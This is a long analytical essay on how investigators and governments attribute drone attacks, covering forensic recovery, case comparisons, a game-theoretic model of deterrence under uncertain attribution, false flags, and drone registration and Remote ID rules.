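Criminal gangs have more experience with armed drones than most private attackers. Police said members of the Comando Vermelho gang dropped explosives on officers from drones on 28 October 2025, during a huge police raid on two groups of favelas in Rio de Janeiro. Investigators needed no forensic work to blame the gang, because it controlled the area and was fighting the police there, but this did not identify the members who had flown the drones. At least 121 people died in the raid, most of them killed by the police, and the drones were a minor part of any investigation compared with those deaths.

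Where several armed groups compete, it can be hard to establish even which group carried out an attack. In August 2025 attackers brought down a police helicopter near Amalfi, Colombia, reportedly with a drone, and killed at least 12 officers. President Gustavo Petro first blamed the Gulf Clan, a drug-trafficking organisation, suggesting it was retaliating for the seizure of its cocaine. Officials then attributed the attack to a faction of former FARC guerrillas. Motive was not a reliable way to identify the attackers, because both groups trafficked drugs and had reasons to attack the police.

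Plots that fail before launch are a different kind of evidence. One against a Ukrainian intelligence official failed in June 2026. In November 2024 the FBI arrested a man in Nashville, Tennessee, and accused him of preparing to fly an explosive drone into an electricity substation. He had described his plan to people secretly working for the FBI. His target was similar to the one in Hershey, but investigators knew who he was before he launched anything.

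This supports the sceptics' argument that preparing an attack exposes people, though only when they need help or talk too much. It doesn't show whether police could have traced the drone afterwards.

### How far each investigation got

The table shows the furthest link in the attribution chain that investigators are publicly known to have reached. "Suspected" means officials blamed someone without proving it in a court that outsiders would trust.

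| Case | What investigators recovered | Furthest link reached | Time taken | Anyone punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leipzig/Halle, 2026 | Drones, explosives, antenna, DNA | Two participants identified; Russia suspected as sponsor | About four weeks | No arrests announced by 6 November |
| Fakhrizadeh, 2020 | Damaged gun and truck | Israel suspected as sponsor; alleged smugglers convicted | Days for the sponsor, about four years for the smugglers | Three men executed after disputed trials |
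| Caracas, 2018 | Drone remains, video | Alleged operators and organisers | One day to the first arrests | 17 convicted after a disputed trial |
| Baghdad, 2021 | Drone remains | Militias suspected | Days | Nobody publicly |
| Hershey, 2020 | Largely intact drone | Maker and model | No operator after more than a year | Nobody |
| Gatwick, 2018 | No drone | None | Closed after nine months | Nobody; an innocent couple arrested |
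| Copenhagen and Munich, 2025 | No drone made public | None; Russia suspected by some officials | Unresolved | Nobody for flying a drone |
| Rio de Janeiro, 2025 | Video of the attack | Gang | Same day | No drone pilot publicly named |

Governments often suspect a sponsor before they can identify the operator. Iran blamed Israel before it could say who had helped with the killing, and Iraqi officials suspected the militias without naming anyone who had launched the drones. When an attack is political, a government has few likely enemies to consider, so it can blame one without tracing most of the links between the drone and its sponsor. Prosecutors need those links because they have to show in court what a particular person did.

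No trustworthy court convicted the person who ordered an attack in any of these cases. Police have done better in ordinary harassment cases, such as that of the Virginia chimney sweep who pleaded guilty, because the person who wanted the harm also flew the drone. Investigators have the worst record when a sponsor uses other people to carry out an attack, although the forecasters concentrate on people who act alone.

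### What laboratories can recover

Kumar and Kothari recovered a whole mission plan from a home-built drone at their institute in India, and other studies have tested factory-made models. In 2016 Graeme Horsman examined a Parrot Bebop and could reconstruct where it had flown from data on the drone and on the device used to control it. Identifying the owner was harder if police had only the drone.

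In 2017 Devon Clark and colleagues at the University of New Haven studied the DJI Phantom III, then one of the most popular drones. It stored its flight records in encrypted files in a proprietary format. The researchers worked out the format and published a free program to read it. They also decoded the positions, flight times and battery levels stored in files on the phone that had controlled the drone. By comparing the two sets of records, they could link a user to a particular drone. They advised examiners not to switch on a recovered drone, since that creates a new file and can change the evidence.

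Examiners may have to repeat this work for each new model, and few police forces can do it themselves. In 2018 the American standards agency NIST began publishing copies of the data from 14 common drone models that a private laboratory had bought, flown and taken apart. Examiners can use these copies to practise and to check whether their software reads the data correctly.

Such research gives encouraging results about what an intact drone contains. It is a weaker guide to how often investigations succeed, because the researchers chose the drones, knew who had flown them and usually had the controller. The investigators in Hershey had none of these advantages. The 14 specialists whom Grispos and colleagues questioned had worked on real incidents and were much less optimistic, though they gave no success rate either.

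An explosion makes biological evidence harder to recover but does not always destroy it. Since 2004, several laboratory studies have recovered DNA from fragments of exploded pipe bombs, although often only a partial profile. A partial profile may rule out suspects or support other evidence even if it is not good enough to search a national database. If the detonator at Leipzig had worked, investigators might have lost whatever evidence was on the drone, but they could still have found the antenna in the tree and the equipment the attackers left elsewhere.

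Laboratories can also compare explosives, circuit boards and soldering with those from earlier attacks. Dobrindt and Wadephul relied on such comparisons. They can link several attacks to one workshop before anyone knows where it is, and a mistake in one attack can then help investigators solve the others. In September 2026 federal prosecutors were examining whether drone parts found near a military airfield in Lower Saxony were connected with Leipzig (Die Sachsen News' *Drohnenfund* (2026)). Investigators can also use a separate method, tracing individual military components back through their suppliers.

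### Why the known cases are a poor sample

The cases in the table are famous, and famous cases get more resources. The Leipzig investigation involved federal prosecutors, several police forces and foreign databases. The woman on the Virginia farm, by contrast, had to wait for a friend's colleague to arrange a detection tower. If Germany needed an effort on that scale to identify two people, a local force with a damaged drone and one detective is unlikely to do as well.

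Minor cases become known mainly when police solve them. In October 2024 officers on drone-defence duty in Leipzig reported an illegal flight over the city centre at noon, and by about 12:35 they had found someone with a drone (Peters and Sader (2024), in *Drohnenflug im Flugbeschränkungsgebiet*). They already had detection equipment in the area, and the person had probably not tried to hide. The police press office publicised the case, but it would have had nothing to report if nobody had detected the flight.

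An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose there are 100 drone attacks, of which 20 are serious and 80 are minor. Police trace 12 of the serious ones and 16 of the minor ones, so the true success rate is

(12 + 16) / 100 = 28 per cent.

Suppose newspapers report every serious attack, but report a minor one only if police find the operator. Readers then hear of 20 + 16 = 36 attacks, and the success rate appears to be

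28 / 36 ≈ 78 per cent.

False sightings make investigations look less successful than they are, because each one counts as a failure to find an operator. During a wave of drone reports in New Jersey in late 2024, the FBI received more than 5,000 tips, of which only about 100 led to further investigation. Federal agencies concluded that people had seen lawful drones, aeroplanes, helicopters and stars. Suppose police find the operator in 5 of 100 reported airport incidents, an apparent success rate of 5 per cent. If 60 of the reports involved no drone, the rate for real drones is 5 out of 40, or 12.5 per cent.

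The two errors do not cancel out neatly, because selective reporting mostly affects stalking and other small crimes, while false sightings mostly affect airports and military bases. A single figure for "drone incidents", such as the one Police Scotland publishes, contains both errors.

Failed attacks are also overrepresented among the informative cases. The Hershey drone crashed and the one at Leipzig did not explode, so investigators could examine both. But a successful attack would have had victims, and a death brings detectives, autopsies and witnesses who might ignore a crashed drone. It is unclear which effect is larger.

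Secrecy can make a solved case look unsolved, because an intelligence agency may know exactly who launched a drone but keep quiet to protect an informant. The agency may also let a minister sound more certain than its secret evidence justifies. Some of the cases are still recent. The Caracas convictions came four years after the attack, and the Vilnius trial was still running two years after the parcel caught fire, so it is too early to count the Leipzig drone case as a failure of the courts.

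### Most of these machines had human pilots

Almost every machine in these cases had a pilot, although the forecasters worry most about machines that need none. At Leipzig the attackers used an antenna to control their drones. In Caracas people steered the drones by radio. The gun that killed Fakhrizadeh had software to correct its aim, but a person identified him and decided to fire. There is no public sign that the drones in Hershey or Rio chose their own targets. Nobody found a drone at Gatwick, so nobody can say how any drone there was controlled.

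The exception is the Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, whose software picked the target. Because of the war, Ukrainian investigators could easily tell which army had sent it, but they found no link to an individual operator. One wartime case cannot show how well police could trace an autonomous drone from an unknown sender, but it fits the expectation that autonomy mainly hides the operator.

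An autonomous version of the Leipzig attack would probably have left less evidence near the airport but most of the evidence of preparation. Investigators found DNA on the antenna and on the tin of explosives. The antenna was there because the drones needed a control link, which autonomous drones might not have needed. But somebody has to prepare the explosives for any explosive drone, however it steers. The organiser's flights, the hired car, the visa, the launch site and the person on the e-bike also had nothing to do with who or what was steering.

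That reasoning depends on a conspiracy of several people who had to travel, meet and store equipment. A lone attacker who launches an autonomous drone from his own garden would leave far fewer such traces, and no investigation in the public record has had to find such an attacker.

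## Whether doubt about the attacker weakens deterrence

When a private attacker becomes harder to identify, the expected punishment falls, so deterrence weakens. Between states the effect is more complicated, because a government that suspects a sponsor but cannot prove it may retaliate against the wrong country, and any country considering an attack knows this. In 2010 the US deputy defence secretary, William Lynn, remarked that a missile comes with a "return address" and a computer virus generally does not. An attack drone falls between the two, because it leaves wreckage but several governments and militias may fly the same model.

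### A game with several suspects

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models how doubt about the attacker affects deterrence when there is more than one suspect. It was written with cyberattacks in mind, but the mathematics applies equally to drones.

Their game has one defender and several potential attackers. Chance gives at most one of them an opportunity to attack, and that player decides whether to take it. The defender then receives a signal, which stands for all its evidence about what happened, such as the type of weapon and the direction it came from. Because the signal can be wrong, the defender may see an attack where there was none, miss a real one, or blame the wrong player. Finally, the defender decides whether to retaliate, and against whom.

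An attacker gains x from attacking and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. The defender gains y, a number between 0 and 1, from hitting the guilty player. If it hits an innocent one it gets y − 1, which is a loss. When the defender thinks a suspect is guilty with probability b, its average gain from retaliating is

b × y + (1 − b) × (y − 1) = y − (1 − b),

so it retaliates only if b is greater than 1 − y. A government with a y of 0.1 has to be more than 90 per cent sure.

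Attackers anticipate this decision. An attack is worthwhile if x exceeds the amount by which attacking raises the chance of retaliation. If a country faces a 40 per cent chance of retaliation when it attacks and, because of false alarms, a 10 per cent chance when it does nothing, only the 30-point difference deters it. False alarms therefore weaken deterrence even when the defender never misses an attack.

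### Wreckage that fits more than one suspect

Suppose a drone hits a power station, and the government has three suspects. From past behaviour it gives a hostile neighbour a probability of 0.5, a militia 0.3 and a distant rival 0.2. The wreckage matches the neighbour's design. Investigators think there is a 0.9 chance of finding such wreckage if the neighbour attacked, but only a 0.03 chance if either of the others did. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update probabilities on new evidence, multiplies each suspect's starting probability by the chance of the evidence and divides by the total. For the neighbour this gives

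0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.03) = 0.45 / 0.465 ≈ 0.97.

A government that requires 0.9 would retaliate. Now suppose that other workshops have copied the design, so that the chance of such wreckage is 0.6 if the militia or the rival attacked. The neighbour's probability becomes

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.60,

and the same government would do nothing. It has the same wreckage and may have an equally good laboratory. It would need further evidence at least six times as likely if the neighbour was guilty as if one of the others was, perhaps a radar track from the border. Not much copying is needed to have this effect. Once the chance that the militia or the rival would use the design rises above 0.1, the neighbour's probability drops below 0.9.

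The government could lower its requirement to 0.6, but if its estimates are right, four in ten retaliations on such evidence would hit an innocent country.

The starting probabilities matter too, and they depend on how everyone behaves. Suppose the neighbour begins to attack twice as often and the others do not change. The suspects' relative weights go from 5:3:2 to 10:3:2. After an attack with the copied design, the militia's probability falls from 0.24 to

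3 × 0.6 / (10 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.6) = 1.8 / 12 = 0.15.

The militia now draws less suspicion when it attacks, even though it has done nothing to hide. It does not know exactly how sure the government must be before retaliating, so less suspicion means a lower chance of retaliation, and some attacks that were too risky become worthwhile. The main result of Baliga and colleagues is that when one suspect becomes more aggressive, all the others do too. The others' extra attacks then draw some suspicion away from the neighbour, which emboldens it further.

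The process does not escalate without limit, because suspicion depends on each suspect's rate of attack relative to the others'. If all three suspects doubled their attacks, the weights would still be 5:3:2 and none of them would be better hidden. The game always has exactly one equilibrium, a set of strategies that no player wants to change.

A government therefore cannot deter its enemies one at a time. Wolitzky told MIT News that North Korea and Iran could attack with impunity if the United States always retaliated first against Russia and China. He and his co-authors recommend concentrating on the adversaries that are easiest to deter, who may not be the most aggressive. These are the ones whose attacks are easy to attribute or who would respond most to a slightly greater threat.

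### When better detection makes things worse

Baliga and colleagues show that detecting more attacks can backfire on a government. In their invented example, Iran is the defender, and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. The two are equally likely to have an opportunity to attack. Iran retaliates against a country only if it is more than 75 per cent sure that country attacked.

At first Iran misses a third of all attacks. Every Israeli attack that it detects looks Israeli. Detected Saudi attacks look Saudi half the time and Israeli the other half. In equilibrium Israel takes 80 per cent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia takes 50 per cent. When an attack looks Israeli, the probability that Israel did it is

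(0.8 × 2/3) / (0.8 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1/3) ≈ 0.76,

which is just enough for Iran to retaliate. An attack that looks Saudi is certainly Saudi, so Iran retaliates then too.

Iran now improves its sensors and detects every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss look Saudi. An attack that looks Saudi is now more likely to be Israeli, though not by enough to justify hitting either country, so Iran does nothing. Saudi Arabia no longer fears retaliation for such attacks and starts to take every opportunity. That in turn weakens the evidence against Israel. When an attack looks Israeli, the probability that Israel did it falls to

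(0.8 × 2/3) / (0.8 × 2/3 + 1 × 1/3) ≈ 0.62,

and Iran stops retaliating altogether. Israel then takes every opportunity as well. Iran has better sensors than before, and the share of opportunities that end in an attack has risen from 65 to 100 per cent.

Greater certainty can also encourage attacks when there is only one suspect. Suppose the United States sees evidence pointing to North Korean servers after 75 per cent of North Korean attacks, but also 25 per cent of the time when there has been no attack. With the payoffs in the paper's example, North Korea attacks a quarter of the time. American analysts then learn to recognise a piece of code that only North Korea uses, and they find it in a quarter of attacks. Suspicious traffic without the code now looks less like an attack, because analysts would sometimes find the code in a real one. The United States therefore retaliates less often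 on such evidence, and North Korea attacks a third of the time. The same could happen with drones if investigators came to expect DNA or a familiar circuit board and hesitated when they found neither.

These results assume that attackers know what the defender can detect. They also leave out other benefits of detection, such as time to shoot a drone down or close a runway. In the model, some improvements always strengthen deterrence, such as reducing false alarms or detecting more attacks of a kind that the defender can attribute to the right suspect. A network of sensors that counted drones over a country without showing whose they were could weaken deterrence.

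A government can also weaken deterrence by giving itself a milder way to retaliate, such as expelling diplomats. When it is unsure who attacked, it will be tempted to choose the milder option where it might otherwise have retaliated more harshly, and attackers will expect this. It can strengthen deterrence by committing in advance to retaliate harshly after some attacks, but not all. In one of the paper's examples, a defender that can commit in advance retaliates three-quarters of the time on its best evidence, instead of half. It never retaliates on middling evidence, because the threat deters some attacks and a larger share of the middling signals are therefore false alarms.

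Allies who have to decide together face a related problem, because rules that make retaliation more certain also make mistakes more likely. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) models a coalition of four members who vote on whether to retaliate. It finds that when two votes are enough, the coalition responds to about 92 per cent of real attacks, averaged over most of the cases it considers. Suppose, for example, that each member recognises a real attack 70 per cent of the time and wrongly sees one 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others. If two votes are enough, the coalition retaliates after 92 per cent of real attacks and 5 per cent of false ones. If all four must agree, it hardly ever makes a mistake, but it retaliates after only 24 per cent of real attacks. Real allies share intelligence, so they would often be wrong together, and extra votes would protect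 them less than in this calculation.

### How sure a government has to be

The figure of 0.9 is artificial, since neither courts nor governments usually put a number on their doubt. The standard depends on what the accuser wants to do:

| Decision | What the accuser must show | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Convict a person | This person committed the crime, with the required intent | Beyond reasonable doubt |
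| Hold a state responsible before the International Court of Justice | State officials did it, or others did it on the state's instructions or under its control | Varies; "fully conclusive" evidence for the gravest charges |
| Use force in self-defence | An armed attack for which the target is responsible, and a need to use force | No agreed level; a state that is wrong has broken the law |
| Expel diplomats | Nothing in law | Whatever persuades the government and its allies |

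Supplying the weapon is not enough to make a state legally responsible for an attack. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. It ruled that arming them was unlawful, but that the United States was not responsible for the rebels' abuses because it did not have "effective control" of the operations in which they were committed. By the same reasoning, a government that gives drones to a militia may break the law by supplying them but not be legally responsible for every strike.

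The court has also ruled on a case similar to the wreckage example. In April 1988 an American frigate, the *Samuel B. Roberts*, hit a mine in the Persian Gulf. Divers found other mines nearby with serial numbers matching a known Iranian series, and four days after the explosion the US Navy attacked Iranian oil platforms. In 2003 the court called the evidence of Iranian responsibility "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", and decided that it did not justify the attack.

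A state can sometimes be held responsible for an attack even when nobody knows who carried it out. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in the Corfu Channel, in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned passing ships. By the same reasoning, a government that knowingly lets people launch drones from its territory might be liable even if nobody identified the pilot. However, the court said that control of a territory does not prove knowledge of everything that happens there.

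States can choose how much of their evidence to publish. In 2018 Britain's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said that international law did not oblige a government to reveal the basis for an accusation. Germany kept its best evidence secret when it closed a Russian consulate over the Leipzig drones. That secrecy is defensible because Germany can reverse the closure. A missile strike cannot be undone, so a government ought to be much surer who attacked it before ordering one.

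### False flags

A false flag is an attack that one party disguises as another's. It can lead a government to strike the wrong country even when the forensic work is good. Suppose the militia in the wreckage example secretly obtains one of the neighbour's drones, but investigators still put the chance of this at only 3 per cent. They will calculate a 97 per cent chance that the neighbour is guilty, and their government will strike an innocent state. The calculation can be no more reliable than the estimate of how many people have the drone.

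The militia escapes punishment, and the innocent state may strike back, which could be what the militia wanted. Baliga and colleagues suggest that doubt may occasionally limit the damage, because if the government retaliates covertly, its mistaken target may not know whom to hit in return.

In their model, an imitator prefers to copy a country that is already aggressive and whose own attacks are easy to detect and identify. Evidence against such a country is more convincing, so the imitator attracts less suspicion. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence hacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea using North Korean internet addresses. North Korea was a good choice because it already had a reputation for hacking.

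Drones offer similar opportunities. Lithuanian intelligence has warned that Russia is considering attacks on infrastructure in the Baltic states, and Bajarūnas's *A Possible Russian False-Flag Drone Operation in the Baltic States* discusses how Russia might use captured or copied Ukrainian drones for a false-flag attack. He does not think such an attack is imminent. The United States has built a drone called LUCAS, modelled on Iran's Shahed-136. In March 2026 Iran's military accused the United States and Israel of using it against civilian targets in the region to frame Iran (ANI's *Tehran alleges US, Israel using rebranded Shahed kamikaze drone copies* (2026)). Iran was at war with both countries and had an obvious reason to make that accusation. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* reports that the United Arab Emirates displayed wreckage that month which it identified as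 three Shahed models, and a copy of one model would not explain the other two.

Alleging a false flag is much easier than carrying one out. Russian disinformation channels were already blaming Ukraine while Russian drones were still over Poland on the night of 9 September 2025 (Bryjka and Wójtowicz, *Russia Launches Drone and Disinformation Attack on Poland*, 2025). In August 2026, two drones hit the office of the prime minister of Iraq's autonomous Kurdistan region and the home of its intelligence chief. The region's counter-terrorism service said they were Hadid-110 drones launched from Iran (Mahmoud, *Drone attacks target Kurdistan prime minister's office in Erbil*, 2026). Iran's state broadcaster quoted a senior Iranian source who called the attack a "false flag" (Press TV, *Drone attack on Iraqi Kurdistan's PM office a 'false flag' operation*, 2026). Most such claims are probably untrue,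 but every real copy of a drone makes the next claim harder to dismiss.

### What cyberattacks have taught

Governments have been trying to deter anonymous computer attacks for nearly thirty years. In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action in Iraq, somebody broke into its military networks through computers in Abu Dhabi. Investigators at first blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The hackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges for more than a year, but Iran mistakenly blamed faulty parts, incompetence and saboteurs at home, so it had nobody abroad to retaliate against.

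Doubt also held the United States back over China. Investigators traced Titan Rain, a series of intrusions in the early 2000s, to Chinese addresses. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* explains that the investigators could not rule out Chinese civilians acting alone or another country hiding behind China. This fits the model well, since a country that everyone already suspects is convenient to hide behind.

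Attribution has since improved. The United States blamed North Korea for the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures within a month, and in 2020 it charged six named Russian officers over attacks including the one on the Olympics. It has not been able to arrest them, and Russian hacking has continued. This suggests that doubt about the attacker was only part of the reason deterrence was weak.

These episodes illustrate the model but do not really test it, because Baliga and colleagues offer examples rather than statistics, and nobody can count the attacks that governments considered and abandoned. It is also unclear whether new technology will make attackers easier or harder to identify. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that AI could help investigators sift large amounts of evidence, but could also make attackers harder to tell apart if they all use similar tools or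 imitate each other's style.

Drones should be easier to attribute than software in one respect, because a drone has a limited range and has to fly in from some direction, while a hacker can work from anywhere. This made a difference to attribution in Saudi Arabia in 2019.

### Abqaiq

On 14 September 2019 drones and cruise missiles hit two Saudi oil plants, at Abqaiq and Khurais. The attack disrupted half of the country's oil production, or about 5 per cent of world supply, according to CSIS's *Houthis Strike Saudi Oil Infrastructure*. The Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement that controls much of northern Yemen and was at war with Saudi Arabia, said they had done it with ten drones. The United States, Saudi Arabia and several European governments blamed Iran, which denied it.

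The United Nations was slower to link the weapons to Iran. In December its secretary-general reported that it was "unable to independently corroborate" that they were Iranian (Al Jazeera's *UN monitors say Houthis not behind Saudi Aramco attacks*). A few weeks later a separate panel of experts concluded that the Houthis had not launched the attack (Reuters' *U.N. investigators find Yemen's Houthis did not carry out Saudi oil attack* (2020)). The panel doubted that the weapons could have flown so far from Houthi territory, and noted that they had approached the two plants from northerly directions, while Yemen is to the south (The National). In June 2020, after comparing debris with weapons that the US Navy had seized near Yemen, the UN decided that the missiles were of "Iranian origin" (Bloomberg). Iran replied that the UN lacked the expertise to investigate and had relied partly on American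 seizures (Gulf Business).

The UN's findings cover who made the weapons and the direction they flew in, but not where they were launched, who launched them or who gave the order. Iranian origin alone would prove little, because the Houthis also had Iranian weapons. The case against Iran is strong because the flight paths rule out the obvious alternative. Even so, Abdulghani Al Iryani, a researcher at the Sanaa Centre for Strategic Studies, believed that the Houthis had carried out an attack.

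The Houthis' claim of responsibility does not fit the model neatly. In the model, attackers only want to avoid suspicion and never communicate with the defender, though Baliga and colleagues mention communication as a possible extension. The Houthis, however, publicly took the blame. Saudi Arabia was already bombing them, so they had little to lose by doing so, and the claim made them look powerful while giving Iran some cover.

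Doubt about the attacker probably did not cause the United States and Saudi Arabia to hold back, because both were publicly confident within days that Iran was responsible. The United States imposed sanctions on Iran's central bank and sent troops and air defences to Saudi Arabia, and its officials later described a secret cyber operation, but neither country openly attacked Iran. President Trump had said he would like to avoid a war, and another strike on the oil plants could have hurt Saudi Arabia far more than retaliation would have helped it. The months of uncertainty at the UN may have made restraint easier to defend.

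### Iraqi Kurdistan

In July 2025 drones repeatedly attacked oil fields in Iraqi Kurdistan. Two days of strikes on five fields cut the region's output of about 280,000 barrels a day by about 200,000 (S&P Global's *Drone strikes shut in nearly three-quarters of Iraqi Kurdistan's crude production* (2025)). Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, counted at least 18 drone attacks on the region that month, and nobody claimed responsibility for any of them.

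The wreckage resembled the copied design in the worked example. According to the Washington Institute, at least ten of the attacks were carried out with the Shahed-101, an Iranian-supplied drone that Iran-backed groups in Iraq had used hundreds of times since 2023. The institute names three militias that had the drone. If all three were equally likely to use it, finding one pointed to the militias as a group but did not help show which one was responsible. Two leading militias denied involvement. Ynet's *Drone strikes rock Iraqi Kurdistan as accusations fly* reported that some also suspected Israel.

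Iraqi investigators soon had better evidence than the wreckage. By 18 July a government committee had found that the drones were foreign-made and that a single perpetrator had launched them from identified places inside Iraq (Peregraf's *Iraq Uncovers Source of Drone Attacks on Kurdistan Region's Energy Infrastructure* (2025)). An official said the government had identified the party responsible, but he would not name it (Kurdistan24's *Iraq Says It Has Identified Drone Attackers on KRG Oil Infrastructure*). In August the deputy speaker of Iraq's parliament said the government knew who the attackers were and which groups they belonged to.

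A Kurdish official openly blamed "criminal militias on the Iraqi government payroll", meaning the Popular Mobilisation Forces, a group of mostly Shia militias that is formally part of the Iraqi state. Baghdad rejected the accusation. Kurdish leaders were in a long dispute with Baghdad over oil and had their own reasons to blame its allies, and neither side published enough evidence for outsiders to judge. But a government that says it has identified an attacker and refuses to name it cannot blame poor forensics for its failure to act.

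Drones had already hit Khor Mor, the gas field that supplies most of the region's power stations, at least nine times between 2023 and February 2025, and one strike killed four workers. Human Rights Watch (2025) found that the Iraqi government had never published the results of an investigation or held anyone accountable.

### Knowing and choosing not to act

The model cannot explain this kind of inaction, because Baliga and colleagues isolated the effect of doubt by assuming that the defender would always want to retaliate if it knew who was guilty. The defender retaliates when its belief in a suspect's guilt exceeds 1 − y. If that assumption is dropped, y can be negative, as it is when retaliation would start a civil war or bring down the government. With a y of −0.2, the required probability is 1.2, so the defender would not retaliate even if it were certain of the suspect's guilt.

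A government that does not know who attacked it looks much the same from outside as one that is afraid to respond, because both announce an investigation and then do nothing. The frightened government may even pretend to be in doubt, since that is less embarrassing than looking weak. How officials handle the evidence is a better clue. If they do not know who is responsible, they have reason to publish pictures of the wreckage, ask witnesses to come forward and invite foreign experts. German police, for example, appealed for help with the Leipzig case. Officials who know but are afraid to act tend to keep their findings secret.

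The remedies differ as well. Better laboratories and more sensors help a government that cannot identify an attacker, but they would have done little for the owners of the Kurdish oil fields, who needed the Iraqi government to confront armed groups with seats in parliament. An outside body that could publish its own findings might have helped more, by making it harder for the government to stay silent.

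A third possibility is to hold a government responsible for attacks launched from its territory. On 11 September 2026 Saudi Arabia announced that drones launched from Iraq had hit its East-West pipeline, which carries oil to the Red Sea. It did not need to name a militia, and said it would hold back for now, at the Iraqi prime minister's request, to give Iraq a chance to prevent further attacks (Xinhua's *Saudi Arabia says drone attack on East-West Pipeline launched from Iraq* (2026)). The threat gave Baghdad a reason to act against groups it had previously left alone. Baliga and colleagues warn against making this a general rule for cyberattacks, because a hacker can easily route an attack through an innocent country. The rule is more reasonable for drones, which somebody has to launch from the ground, but it could still punish Iraqis for attacks their government was too weak to stop. It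 would also give Iraq's enemies a reason to launch drones from there.

Eight weeks later, on 8 November, three drones hit Khor Mor again and halted production, according to a Kurdish official quoted in Xinhua's *Gas field in Iraq's Kurdistan region hit by drone attack, probe ordered* (2026). Iraq's prime minister ordered a joint investigation with the Kurdish authorities. Iraqi sources told the Kurdish broadcaster Kurdistan24 that the drones had probably come from around Tuz Khurmatu (*Iraqi Sources Say Drone That Hit Khor Mor Was Launched from Tuz* (2026)). This time Baghdad was willing to name a culprit. Within three days an Iraqi security chief had blamed a Kurdish group, and a Kurdish minister had dismissed this as "nonsense" (Shehadi (2026), in *Kurdish minister rebuts 'nonsense' claims over Khor Mor gasfield attack*).

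## Registration and broadcast identity

Investigators in Germany, Saudi Arabia and Iraq had to work backwards from wreckage. To make tracing easier, engineers, lawyers and legislators have proposed since 2010 that owners register their robots, as motorists register cars, and that each robot carry or broadcast a number that leads to its entry. Large systems of this kind now exist for drones in several countries and for humanoids in China. Police can use the drone systems to find whoever registered a drone, while the Chinese humanoid code, as officials have described it so far, leads to the manufacturer.

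### From a research council's principle to licence plates

In September 2010 a British funding body, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, brought specialists together to draw up principles for robotics. One principle was that it should be possible to find out who is responsible for any robot. The group reasoned that a robot is a tool and can never be legally responsible for anything, so a person it injures has to find a human being who is. Britain kept a register of who was responsible for each car but had none for cats and dogs, and the group thought robots should be treated like cars, because victims might want compensation. It allowed that a register might cover only robots whose ownership was not obvious, such as one that roamed outside a house.

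With attacks in mind, Daniel Suarez proposed in a 2013 talk (transcribed by Amara) that factories burn a cryptographically signed identity into every robot and drone. Anyone could then download an app showing the machines around them, now and in the past. Local authorities would use sensors to look for drones missing from the app's map, and would warn people about them instead of shooting them down. The plan needs the sensors because an assassin's drone would not carry a true identity, so the app alone would never show it.

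In *Self-Defense Against Robots and Drones* (2015), the lawyers Michael Froomkin and Zak Colangelo asked when someone may lawfully damage a robot that seems to threaten them. Under American law, the answer depends mostly on whether the person acted reasonably, and a householder who cannot tell whether a hovering drone is armed, filming or lost may reasonably fear the worst. Froomkin and Colangelo thought people should have fairly broad rights to defend their privacy by force. To make such force less common, they proposed banning armed robots, requiring lights and markings that show what a robot can do, and giving each robot a serial number and a radio chip that identify its owner. Owners would benefit too, since neighbours are less likely to shoot at a drone they can identify.

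In February 2017 the European Parliament passed a resolution on robotics and civil law, by 396 votes to 123, that asked the European Commission to create an EU-wide register of advanced robots, at least for the categories that needed one. Compensation was again a main purpose. The Parliament suggested that anyone who dealt with a robot could use its registration number to find details of a fund that would pay for damage. The Commission never proposed the register. The EU's AI Act of 2024 created a database of certain high-risk AI systems, but it does not list individual robots and their owners.

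In *The Robot Koseki*, the law professor Jones (2018) took as a model Japan's koseki, a family register in which officials record each family's births, adoptions, marriages and deaths. Jones thought family law suited robots because several parties usually contribute to what a robot does, including its manufacturer, programmer, owner and user. He compared robots to "perpetual children", whose parents may have to pay for harm if they failed to take reasonable care to control them. He acknowledged that the comparison is useful only if a victim can find out who the parents are. A similar file for a robot could record each sale and change of software, whereas a serial number alone leads back only to the factory.

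Andra Keay, who ran an American industry association, wanted robots in public places to carry licence plates. Robohub's *Why we need a robot registry* (2020) sets out her plan. Each plate would identify the robot and the organisation responsible for it, and a database would list owners and operators. A later version, Silicon Valley Robotics' *The 5 Laws of Robotics*, extends the plan to any robot a person deals with, even if they only share the pavement with it.

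Apart from Suarez, these writers mostly had in mind owners with nothing to hide, such as a company whose delivery robot has knocked somebody over. A register suits that case well, but a person planning a murder will not register the weapon, so any effect on deliberate attacks must be less direct. Some people register a drone as a hobby and misuse it later, and the register can help trace them. An unregistered machine also attracts attention if nearly everyone else registers.

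### What a drone broadcasts

The American Remote ID rule began to apply to pilots in September 2023. The FAA did not enforce it until March 2024, because add-on transmitters for older drones were scarce. A drone with Remote ID built in broadcasts the following at least once a second, from take-off until it shuts down:

- its serial number, or a temporary number called a session ID
- its position, altitude and velocity
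- the position and altitude of its control station
- the time, and whether there is an emergency

An older drone with an add-on transmitter broadcasts its take-off point in place of the controller's position.

The broadcast uses Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, so anyone close enough with a suitable phone and an app can read it. It does not include a name, so a woman who sees a drone at her window can find out where its pilot is standing but not who the pilot is. The FAA can match the number to its register to find out who registered the drone, and police can do the same through the agency's lookup tool, but only if somebody received the number while the drone was flying or recovered the drone afterwards.

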